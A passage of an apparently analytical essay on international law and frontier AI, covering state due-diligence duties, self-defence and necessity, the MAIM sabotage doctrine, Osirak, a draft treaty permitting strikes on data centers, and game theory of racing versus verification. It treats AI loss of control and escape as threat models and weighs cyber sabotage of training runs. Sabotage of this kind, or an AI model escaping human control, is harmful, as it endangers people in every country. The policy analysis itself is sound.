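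China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so a case against China would have to rest on customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. The United States has ratified the Covenant but maintains that it doesn't apply abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted in 2017 that states can be responsible for environmental damage that reaches people in other countries. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when it rejected a claim by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries over their emissions. Whether states owe duties to people abroad matters less for the gravest AI risks, because a system that nobody could control would also threaten people in the country that built it, and they wouldn't need to show that their government owes anything to foreigners.

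### How much evidence, and for what?

In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice could rely on decades of reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and it called the risk indisputably established. AI has no scientific body with the same standing. States still have the duty despite the weaker evidence, because the Court held that they must actively look for the information they need to judge a risk and that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay prevention.

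The Court also expects judges to decide objectively whether a significant risk exists, so President Trump's opinion that the danger is a hoax wouldn't be decisive. His government has agreed with China on a channel for serious AI incidents, which makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen one.

There is probably enough evidence to require governments to study the risk and supervise developers, but a duty to stop would require much more. In the pulp mills case, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duties to inform and negotiate with Argentina, but it refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, if a state's consultations with its neighbors fail, it must take their interests into account but may still go ahead.

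Due diligence could still require a state to stop if no lesser measure would reduce the risk to a tolerable level. Druzin and colleagues come close to this position. They write that if designers can't make AI respect the right to life, states will have to consider whether their AI programs are compatible with that right at all. Britain's AI Security Institute has doubts about current safety techniques, which is a strong reason to demand better evidence before the next large training run. But those doubts don't prove that the techniques will fail, and a court would be unlikely to order a halt without something closer to proof.

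### The nuclear opinion of 1996

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the World Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges answered in 1996 that no rule specifically authorizes them and, by eleven votes to three, that no rule bans them completely. They split seven to seven on a compromise, which passed on the president's casting vote. The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war, but that it couldn't decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense, with a state's survival at stake.

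Someone who wants to keep scaling might invoke that exception and argue that national survival depends on winning the AI race. The opinion gives this argument little support. The judges left the survival case undecided rather than permitting it. They were also discussing the use of a weapon against an attacker, whereas a state that trains a larger model is preparing for a danger that may never come. Whether self-defense or necessity could excuse such preparation is a separate question. The General Assembly hadn't asked about building or owning nuclear weapons, so the opinion left the default from the Nicaragua case unchanged.

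The judges did agree unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament under strict and effective international control, and must bring those negotiations to a conclusion. This goes further than an ordinary duty to negotiate, which a state can satisfy by talking sincerely even if the talks produce no agreement.

The duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament rests on Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament. It isn't clear whether the duty binds states outside the treaty. The Marshall Islands sued India and Pakistan, neither of which has joined, but in 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed the cases without deciding that question, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when they were filed.

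No comparable bargain exists for AI, because no country has given up frontier models in return for a promise from the countries that build them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its parties to consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but it doesn't limit compute or cover national defense.

The nearest substitute for a treaty is the duty to cooperate in the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion. The Court held that states don't have to conclude treaties but must make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action. If the same duty applied to AI, the United States would struggle to justify rejecting international controls in principle, though it could cite its new dialogue with China as some effort to cooperate. But the Court derived the duty from a long record of environmental agreements, and there are hardly any agreements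 on AI.

A state can also bind itself through a public promise. In 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests, the Court ruled that French leaders' public statements that the tests would end legally bound France. It therefore never decided whether the tests were lawful, although the case was probably its best chance to rule on the fallout from a weapons program. A president who publicly and clearly promised to cap training compute could create a legal obligation in the same way, without a treaty or another state's agreement.

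### Preparing for war in peacetime

The law of war has detailed rules on when and how states may fight, but Lubin's *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* finds very little in it that would limit military AI in the years before a war starts. The UN Charter's ban on threats of force might cover troops massing on a border, but it hardly applies to writing software. War crimes require a link to an armed conflict. The crime of aggression includes planning and preparation, but its threshold is so high that prosecutors could almost never apply it to developing a weapon.

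The most relevant rule is Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. Only a handful of the protocol's 174 parties have said publicly that they carry out such reviews, and the United States, India, Iran and Israel aren't parties. It is also unclear whether Article 36 covers software that isn't itself a weapon. A general-purpose model would almost certainly go unreviewed until an army adapted it for fighting.

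Lubin illustrates the gap with an imaginary drone fleet called Emberstrike. In peacetime, its engineers train it on data from battles in open country. When commanders send it into a crowded city, it flags people repairing rooftop antennas as threats and raises so many alarms that the commanders start approving strikes without checking the targets. The unlawful killings happen in wartime, but the engineers made them likely years before. Lubin therefore wants a law of just preparation for war, or *jus ante bellum*. States could write new treaties for it, or courts could interpret existing obligations to cover design decisions.

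Lubin argues that the law should change because it barely restrains anyone who wants to build. For now, that premise helps those who want to build. The proposal also concerns a system's design more than its size, so an army could meet Lubin's standards and still train its model with any amount of compute. But the argument for acting early also applies to large training runs, since developers could lose control of a model before anyone uses it.

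### Which conduct would break the law?

A breach wouldn't necessarily lead to a judgment. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the World Court's jurisdiction in 1985, during the Nicaragua case, and China doesn't accept it either. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the Court regards the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm from emissions as one that states owe to the international community as a whole. If the same were true of AI, even a country that had suffered no harm could object to a dangerous training run, but it would still need a court with jurisdiction over the responsible state.

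The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, and neither government could veto the request. Such opinions don't bind states, though Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations* describes them as highly persuasive. The climate opinion carries particular weight because the judges were unanimous, for only the fifth time in nearly 80 years according to the American Society of International Law.

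Compensation is a poor substitute for prevention. Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that liability law mostly applies only within national borders, and that victims struggle to prove what an opaque system did and which of several companies was at fault. The worst harms would cost more than any single state could pay.

The table gives the most likely legal position on different kinds of conduct, assuming that courts would apply due diligence to AI at all.

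| Conduct | Likely position | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the largest model yet, with a license, prior risk assessment and supervision | Lawful | No rule limits compute, and the state has taken care |
| Refusing to sign a treaty on compute | Lawful | States needn't conclude treaties |
| Refusing to discuss shared risks at all | Uncertain | Courts have established the duty to cooperate mainly for the environment |
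| Developing AI weapons without a legal review | A breach for parties to the 1977 protocol | Article 36 |
| Letting companies train frontier models with no risk assessment or supervision | Probably a breach | Due diligence and the right to life |
| Letting a run continue unchanged after official experts warn that it is getting out of control | Very probably a breach | The state knows of the danger |
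| Failing to warn other countries after a dangerous system escapes | Very probably a breach | The Corfu Channel case |

Most governments will fall between careful supervision and none. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked an executive order that had required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Revoking it weakened US due diligence, because officials lost a source of information about the riskiest runs. The White House's later accord with AI companies would count in the government's favor, but a court would also ask whether officials could verify and enforce the companies' promises.

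## Can self-defence justify scaling, or stopping a rival by force?

A government that calls its AI program self-defense is using a term with a fairly narrow legal meaning. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves each member's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council immediately. Article 51 is the main exception to Article 2(4), which forbids states to threaten or use force against one another.

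Lawyers usually judge claims of self-defence by a test that dates from an 1837 raid. In December of that year, British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada into the United States, seized the steamer *Caroline*, which had been supplying Canadian rebels, and set it on fire. At least one American died. When Britain pleaded self-defence, the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that it would have to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Lawyers take three conditions from this exchange: the attack must be imminent, force must be the only way to stop it, and the force used must be proportionate.

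Lawyers and governments still disagree about whether a state may strike before it is attacked. Some read the UN Charter's phrase "if an armed attack occurs" literally, which would rule out striking first. Others, including the American and British governments, think the Charter preserved the older right, associated with the *Caroline* case, to act against an imminent attack. In 2004 a panel advising the UN Secretary-General took the middle position that a state may act alone against an imminent attack but should bring a more distant danger to the Security Council.

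### Building a model needs no such excuse

Self-defence excuses the use of force. Training a model uses no force, so a state doesn't need that excuse to train one, just as it doesn't need it to build tanks. "We must scale to defend ourselves" may be a good political or moral argument, but it matters legally only if the scaling breaches some duty, such as the duty to assess the risk and supervise the developer.

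Even then, self-defence would be an odd justification, because no rival has yet launched an armed attack by training a model. Self-defence also mainly excuses what a state does to its attacker. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which set out when a state is responsible for breaking its obligations, accept self-defence as an excuse but leave open how it affects other countries. If careless American scaling endangered Kenya, a threat from China wouldn't obviously excuse that.

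The more natural plea is necessity, under Article 25 of the same articles. These aren't a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treats the plea as part of customary law. A state may rely on it only if:

- breaking the obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
- the breach doesn't seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole;
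- the state hasn't contributed to the situation;
- the obligation itself doesn't rule out the plea.

A plea of necessity is occasionally justified. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and began to spill oil. After salvage failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and nobody protested. But courts have mostly been strict. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected the plea from Hungary, which had abandoned its share of a dam project on the Danube because it feared for its drinking water and wildlife.

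### Would scaling pass the test?

A government claiming self-defence would first have to identify the breach it wants excused. That breach is probably a failure to take precautions rather than the training run itself, so the government would have to show that it needed to skip the precautions, which is much harder than showing that it needed the model. If the American lead over China is a year, a six-week safety review would use up about a ninth of it.

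**Grave and imminent peril.** The peril could be grave. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state with sole access to superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all fields that matter) could quickly invent new weapons and perhaps overcome nuclear deterrence. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But a government wouldn't have to prove him wrong to show that an essential interest was at stake.

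Imminence is a bigger problem. In the Danube case, the Court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain to arrive, but held that fear of a possible peril isn't enough. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive within a few years is little evidence that a particular rival will build it first and use it to dominate others. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. President Trump says the United States is at least a year ahead, which makes it hard for his government to claim that the peril is imminent. China, which is behind, would have a better case for imminence.

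**The only way.** Hungary also lost because it could have protected its water by other means, even though they would have cost more. A state that scales has several alternatives to consider:

- It could propose a specific, checkable limit to its rival, which neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly done.
- It could prepare to withstand a rival's AI. RAND, an American research organization, has published a strategy called "AGI Rideout", which would make the AI industry more resilient and develop defenses against AI-enabled weapons. The strategy doesn't depend on winning the race or on slowing it.
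- It could threaten penalties for specific hostile acts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit itself to responses such as sanctions if a foreign state steals a model's weights or attacks AI infrastructure.

None of these is certain to work. But under Article 25 the government would have to show that none of them would, and it can't do that without having seriously tried or at least studied them.

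**No serious harm to others.** Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of what it builds. A state that scales up to avoid the first danger increases the other two, which also threaten countries that aren't racing. A court would probably count those risks even if the government argued that Article 25 concerns harm, not risk, because the peril the government invokes is also only a risk.

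**No contribution to the peril.** In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Trump has since written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). If China did begin to race in earnest, it could point to statements like these as the reason. But courts don't apply this condition very predictably. After Argentina's financial collapse in 2001, foreign investors brought separate claims against the country, and arbitrators disagreed about whether the government had substantially contributed to the crisis.

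The plea of necessity would probably fail on several of these grounds, and the leading state would find it hardest to make. Even if the plea succeeded, it would excuse a breach only while the peril lasted, and the state might still owe compensation.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If a rival's superintelligence is a mortal threat, a state might try to stop the rival instead of racing it. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, predicted that great powers would do this. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, with strikes on data centers.

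MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, because it works by wrecking a project before it is finished rather than by threatening retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that sabotage can therefore deter even if nobody can prove who did it. They also recommend MAIM as a policy, under which states would tell each other which kinds of development they would disrupt, escalate in steps, avoid hardening their data centers in ways that look like preparation for a breakout, and gradually add verification. Their main red line is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human researchers.

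In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney splits the prediction into three premises. For simplicity, the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur.

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
| --- | --- |
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | about 60% |
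| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

The product of these probabilities is about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgment, and the product is sensitive to them. Lowering each probability by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising each by ten points gives 39%.

The first premise depends on a small lead growing into a decisive one, most plausibly because AI takes over AI research. Many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might not see the danger in time. It might also see no danger because it expects to catch up. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford thinks stealing American models could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind.

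The difficulty with the second premise is knowing when to act. Delaney notes that the United States could enlarge its data centers and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. That's a fair point about deterrence, but everyone would notice a power cut, while an AI project might reach the point that warrants action without any outward sign.

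Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object to the third premise. They argue that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it may as well continue and hope its program survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would slow it down. They are probably right about the cost, but a state that has built its data centers inside a mountain will be harder to stop next time and harder to inspect.

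### Is a training run an armed attack?

Hendrycks and Khoja write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". The RAND critics called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the critics had mistaken self-defense for aggression.

Under current law, a training run is not an armed attack that justifies force in self-defence. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. An American training run destroys nothing in China, and the danger lies in what the United States might do with the finished model. A Chinese strike would therefore be preventive rather than pre-emptive. A pre-emptive strike meets an attack that is about to happen, while a preventive one stops a rival from growing stronger. In *The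 Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash use "preventive war" to describe the risk that states may fight to gain AI's advantages or deny them to a rival. If the law allowed preventive war, almost any declining power could lawfully attack a rising one.

The best reply on behalf of MAIM is that a threat should count as imminent when the victim has its last chance to act. Some government lawyers already read imminence roughly this way for terrorist attacks, where the victim may never learn the date. If superintelligence would make any later defence hopeless, the last chance comes before training ends. But this reading still requires that somebody intends to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja are surely right that Russia wouldn't trust American promises to use superintelligence peacefully, but that doesn't show that the United States is planning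 an attack. If distrust were enough, every arms programme that a rival distrusted would be an imminent threat.

A developer's intention matters less if the fear is loss of control, because an escaped system could do enormous damage abroad even if its developer meant no harm. But that would be an accident, and a state that bombs a foreign laboratory to prevent an accident is pleading necessity, not self-defence. Under the articles on state responsibility, necessity can't excuse aggression.

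A few scholars would loosen the rules. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would let AI systems with a physical form authorize pre-emptive force against grave threats that aren't yet imminent. They call their position "highly provocative", and it concerns machines deciding when to use force, so it offers limited support for bombing a machine in training.

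An attacker would also need proof. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected an American claim that destroying Iranian oil platforms was self-defense, partly because the United States hadn't proved that Iran fired the missile and laid the mine that prompted the strikes. Evidence about AI would be worse, because satellites can't show what a site's chips are doing and, according to Rendall and colleagues, current assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

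But much sabotage would fall short of an armed attack, and different rules apply to it. Most of the examples in the table come from Delaney's list of what a saboteur might do, which ranges from mild to severe.

| Action | Likely legal character | What the saboteur could plead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spying on a rival's research | No general ban in peacetime | Usually needs no plea |
| Corrupting a training run by cyberattack, with no physical damage | Probably unlawful interference, but not an armed attack | Countermeasures or necessity |
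| Secretly blowing up a data center | Use of force | Self-defense only |
| Killing leading researchers | Use of force and a breach of the right to life | Self-defense only, and very rarely |
| Missile strikes on data centers | Armed attack | Self-defense only |

Countermeasures are steps short of force that would normally be illegal, but that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. They must be proportionate, and the injured state should usually demand compliance first. If a government let its companies train frontier models with no supervision, a rival could argue that it had breached the legal duties discussed earlier and that a limited cyberattack was a lawful countermeasure. That argument would be much weaker against a government that licensed and tested its largest training runs.

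The ban on threats is a further problem for MAIM, because deterrence relies on threats. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be. A state that announced it would bomb data centers above a certain size might therefore breach the UN Charter before it used any force.

### Osirak

Governments have already had this argument about nuclear reactors. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel said Iraq wanted the reactor for bombs and would start it within months, after which an attack might scatter radioactive material over the city. This last-chance argument was more concrete than any that can yet be made about AI, because the reactor was a single building with a known date for loading fuel.

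The UN Security Council rejected Israel's claim of self-defence twelve days later. *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and considered Iraq entitled to redress. The Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members voted in favor, including the United States, Israel's closest ally.

The Council gave considerable weight to inspections. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and the agency had testified that the safeguards were working. Israel had never joined the treaty. The Council also called the raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. A country would have little reason to admit inspectors if its neighbors might bomb it anyway.

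No AI project has this sort of protection. A state that refuses inspection keeps its rights under the Charter, but if a rival claims to have found something dangerous in that state's data centers, no independent inspector can contradict the claim. So a verifiable regime would help even a government that cared only about protecting its own data centers from attack.

The raid may not have achieved much, either. Iraq then built a much larger secret program to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. AI developers under attack could likewise try to hide their training by spreading it over many small sites.

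The Security Council has since been more lenient. It didn't condemn Israel for destroying a Syrian reactor in 2007, or Israel and the United States for striking Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran's program as an analogy for MAIM. These cases are evidence that powerful states can sometimes carry out such strikes without being condemned, particularly when one of them has a veto. They are weaker evidence that the rule has changed, because the United States still defended its 2025 strikes as collective self-defense under Article 51, alongside an ally already exchanging fire with Iran. The United States and China are not in a comparable conflict.

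### Pre-emption by treaty

MIRI's draft treaty would give its parties a legal right to act pre-emptively. *Article XII* states that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every party, invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, and adds that the speed of the danger may require states to act first. If there is credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to, a party could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying data centers by military force.

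The draft requires the action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the threat as a pretext to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's full version, also provides for inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. A state that bombed a site without first asking for an inspection would have trouble showing that the attack was a last resort.

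Article XII, however, changes what must be imminent. The *Caroline* test requires an imminent attack, but under the draft it's enough that the forbidden development is under way or imminent, even if nobody plans to attack anyone. This might be defensible among states that had signed, because each would have agreed in advance that such work is a threat to all and that others may stop it. But lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent so far ahead to an attack on its own territory, and Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty.

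Force is far harder to justify against states that haven't signed, because a treaty can't take away the rights of a country that never joined it. Yet the draft expressly allows action against non-parties. Without Security Council authorization, the signatories could rely only on Article 51 itself, with the problems over imminence already described. Authorization would solve the legal problem, but any of the five permanent members, which include both leading AI powers, could veto it.

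### The data centers bombed in March 2026

States have already attacked data centers. Early in March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates with drones and damaged a third in Bahrain. On March 5, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran. Moffet and Travers write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that some banks in the Emirates reported outages and that Amazon advised customers to back up critical data and move their work elsewhere.

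These strikes aren't a precedent for MAIM. They took place in a war already under way, and Iran justified them by saying the sites supported its enemies' military and intelligence work, not by claiming to stop a dangerous model. The strikes do show how vulnerable such buildings are, and how the law of war would apply to anyone who attacked them. That law binds both sides, regardless of which was justified in going to war.

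Under the laws of war, a data center is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Moffet and Travers found no public evidence that the Gulf sites met this test, and consider Iran's attacks likely war crimes. They had too little information to judge the strikes in Tehran. Even if an army rents space in a commercial data center, a bomb can't destroy only the army's servers and spare those of a hospital or a water company, so the attack may be indiscriminate or do excessive harm to civilians.

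Unlike these, a site built for training might serve few hospitals or banks, so its loss would do less immediate harm. Delaney suggests that anyone who favors MAIM should want data centers built in remote places for this reason. But a half-trained model does not yet contribute to military action, so the attacker would have to show that the other side intended it for military use. That is difficult with a general-purpose model unless there is a contract or an order as evidence.

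The location of data centers makes force even harder to justify. Chinese companies rent many of their chips in data centers abroad, and American companies have built heavily in the Gulf. To destroy a rival's compute, a state might have to bomb countries that have no part in the dispute and whose governments may not know what foreign companies are training there.

### Can one threat license both the race and the attack?

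Suppose the US government argues that it must scale as fast as it can because any state with sole control of superintelligence would be a mortal threat to all the others. If this is true, the American program is a mortal threat to China, and China is justified in racing for the same reason. And if a mortal threat justifies sabotage or bombing, each country is justified in attacking the other's data centers.

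A government can argue that AI scaling programmes are defensive or that they are attacks, but it can't call its own programme defensive and its rival's an attack when both are doing the same thing. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg held after the Second World War that there can be no self-defence against self-defence. China could therefore have a right to attack an American programme only if that programme were itself an unlawful attack rather than a lawful defence.

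Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a bid for total dominance from an effort to preserve the balance of power. The distinction has some merit, since lawyers also distinguish keeping an army from massing it on a border. But a leader and a follower train their models in much the same way, and a follower that catches up may not stop there. The clearest sign of a bid for dominance would be AI research running without people, which outsiders can't detect without a spy or an inspector. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most frontier AI companies plan to automate their research in this way, so this test might count nearly all of them as seeking dominance.

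A state could instead try to make itself less threatening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States might lower the risk of preventive war by convincing rivals that it wouldn't use an AI advantage to dominate them, though it doesn't rank this above other options. Delaney doubts that any promise made beforehand could bind a state that had become overwhelmingly strong, but mentions the idea of building models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block attempts to create a successor without the same safeguard. China would presumably want a way to verify that the models had this safeguard.

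The danger of losing control supports a more consistent position, because it doesn't depend on who builds the system, but it gives nobody a reason to race. A state that cited this danger to justify stopping a rival would have to stop its own comparable work, as the parties to MIRI's treaty would already have done. Delaney reaches a similar conclusion on practical grounds, arguing that China would probably provoke escalation if it sabotaged American projects while continuing its own, whereas an offer to limit both programs would make the United States more willing to settle. Under Article 25, a state that kept racing would also find it hard to argue that sabotage was the only way to avert the peril, or that it hadn't contributed to the peril itself.

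## Is racing the rational choice when a rival cannot be checked?

A government with no legal excuse for racing might still think stopping would leave it worse off. Racing means scaling as fast as possible to reach more capable AI before a rival does. Whether racing is prudent depends on what the rival is likely to do, and on how the danger of falling behind compares with the danger of the race.

### The case for racing

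One of the fullest recent arguments for staying ahead is *2028* (2026), a policy paper that the AI company Anthropic published in May. It claims that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they act soon, and that the lead would then tend to grow. More compute lets a developer run more experiments and find better methods, and its best models can help build their successors. The paper cites a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If an advantage compounds like this, a country that stops for a year may lose much more than a year of its lead.

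Anthropic also fears what the Chinese government would do with a lead. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, which limits how much they can repress. AI could remove that limit, and it could also change the military balance quickly. If a Chinese developer had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before Americans had anything comparable.

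A large lead might also help with safety. Anthropic thinks talks with China are most likely to be productive if the United States is well ahead, and that closely matched developers feel more pressure to release models without proper tests. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025.

President Trump makes the case more bluntly. In July he told reporters that "America's goal must be to dominate the future", according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), a commentary that disagrees with him. After hosting Xi in September, he said the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", CBS News reported.

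The fear of authoritarian power is the strongest part of this case, because it doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence. The point about leverage is weaker, because a lead helps in negotiations only if the leader might trade some of it away, and Trump has ruled out slowing down. Most of what Anthropic recommends would also hold China back rather than speed America up, such as tighter chip controls and measures to stop Chinese developers from copying American models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from much of this, but a government could do all of it while training its own models more slowly. Someone can therefore want democracies to lead and still want a slower race. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together and for negotiations with authoritarian governments, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not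 yield to an AI slowdown*.

### The view from China

Chinese experts quoted in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) said that both sides of the American debate over slowing AI are trying to contain China and preserve American dominance. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with its own reasons to spread that view, but an official in Beijing could reach it just by reading Anthropic's paper, which proposes to put China one or two years behind and then talk about safety. An official who held that view would see an offer to freeze development as a way to keep China in second place.

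Other accounts are more hopeful. According to an article from CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies center, the two countries are starting to agree that AI safety matters, and they should move quickly. A column in Jewish World Review says the difficulty is persuading Chinese officials that "AI safety" is not another name for holding China back, rather than getting China to take the risks seriously. It argues that trust is unrealistic but that each side could learn to see what the other is doing.

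The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that Chinese developers are careless. China already requires companies to register and test their models, and these rules have not dramatically slowed innovation. This is some evidence that a government can supervise developers without dropping out of the race, although China's rules don't limit compute.

### Two games

Game theorists reduce the problem to a choice each government makes without knowing what the other will do. Suppose a government values joint restraint at 10, a joint race at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. The game it is playing then depends on how much it values racing alone.

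| A government's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 or 12 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 12, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whether the rival holds back (12 against 10) or races (2 against 0). Both governments therefore race and get 2, although both could have had 10 by holding back. Promises don't help, since each side gains by breaking its own.

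If racing alone is worth 8, the game is a trust dilemma. Each government prefers to do whatever its rival does, and both would rather hold back together. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint yields 10p on average, and racing yields 8p + 2(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 50%, so a government should hold back if it thinks p is higher than that and race if it thinks p is lower.

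A government that can't check its rival should always race in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the trust dilemma it should race only if it is suspicious enough of the rival.

### How much detection changes

Verification can make restraint rational even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a government that races in secret has a chance q of being caught in time. If it is caught, its rival races too, and the cheat gets 2 instead of 12. The expected value of cheating is then 2q + 12(1 − q), or 12 − 10q. Once q reaches 20%, cheating is no better than keeping the agreement, which yields 10.

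The general rule is:

detection needed = (racing alone − joint restraint) ÷ (racing alone − joint race)

The share of cheats that inspectors must catch rises quickly with the prize. If racing alone were worth 20, they would have to catch 56%, and if it were worth 100, they would have to catch 92%. Imperfect checks are good enough when the prize is modest, but perhaps not when it is permanent world dominance.

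The 20% figure also assumes that the government is sure its rival is complying. At exactly 20%, any doubt would make racing the better choice. If each side had a 50% chance of catching the other, though, restraint would be better for any government that thought its rival was more than 25% likely to comply, because it would often discover cheating in time to respond.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same logic to a pause in frontier development between a leading country and a follower. In the paper's main example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would escape detection 68% of the time, which a cautious government might well find unacceptable. In the same example, a follower that secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to catch the leader, but one that waited two years would need less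 than six, because both countries would have kept adding chips. An agreement that was safe when the parties signed it could therefore become unsafe without anyone breaking it, unless inspectors got faster.

Negotiators can also reduce the reward for cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building the checks into chips, proposes comparing agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning. It warns that agreements relying only on verification could do badly on this test, since a country could keep all its chips ready and restart suddenly.

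### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of the argument for racing and try to show that they lead to the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational and know this. A state that tried to win would then have to get past three dangers:

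1. **War.** Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it, as the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction also predicts. They might hold off if they didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be nobody to race. They might also hold off if they expected to win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Secrecy would be difficult for such a large project, and spies could help rivals keep pace.
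2. **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's. It would also have to improve very fast to give a decisive advantage, since rivals could match slower progress, and fast improvement would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.
3. **Concentration of power.** The few people in control of the system would have the same advantage over their own country's army, courts and voters. An American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

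This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race for military supremacy, but a weaker one to Anthropic, which describes a contest with no finish line. If AI gives its advantages gradually, war and loss of control are less likely, but so is permanent defeat, which leaves less reason to hurry. The danger to democracy might not deter decision-makers, since a president who expected to control the system could see concentrated power as a benefit.

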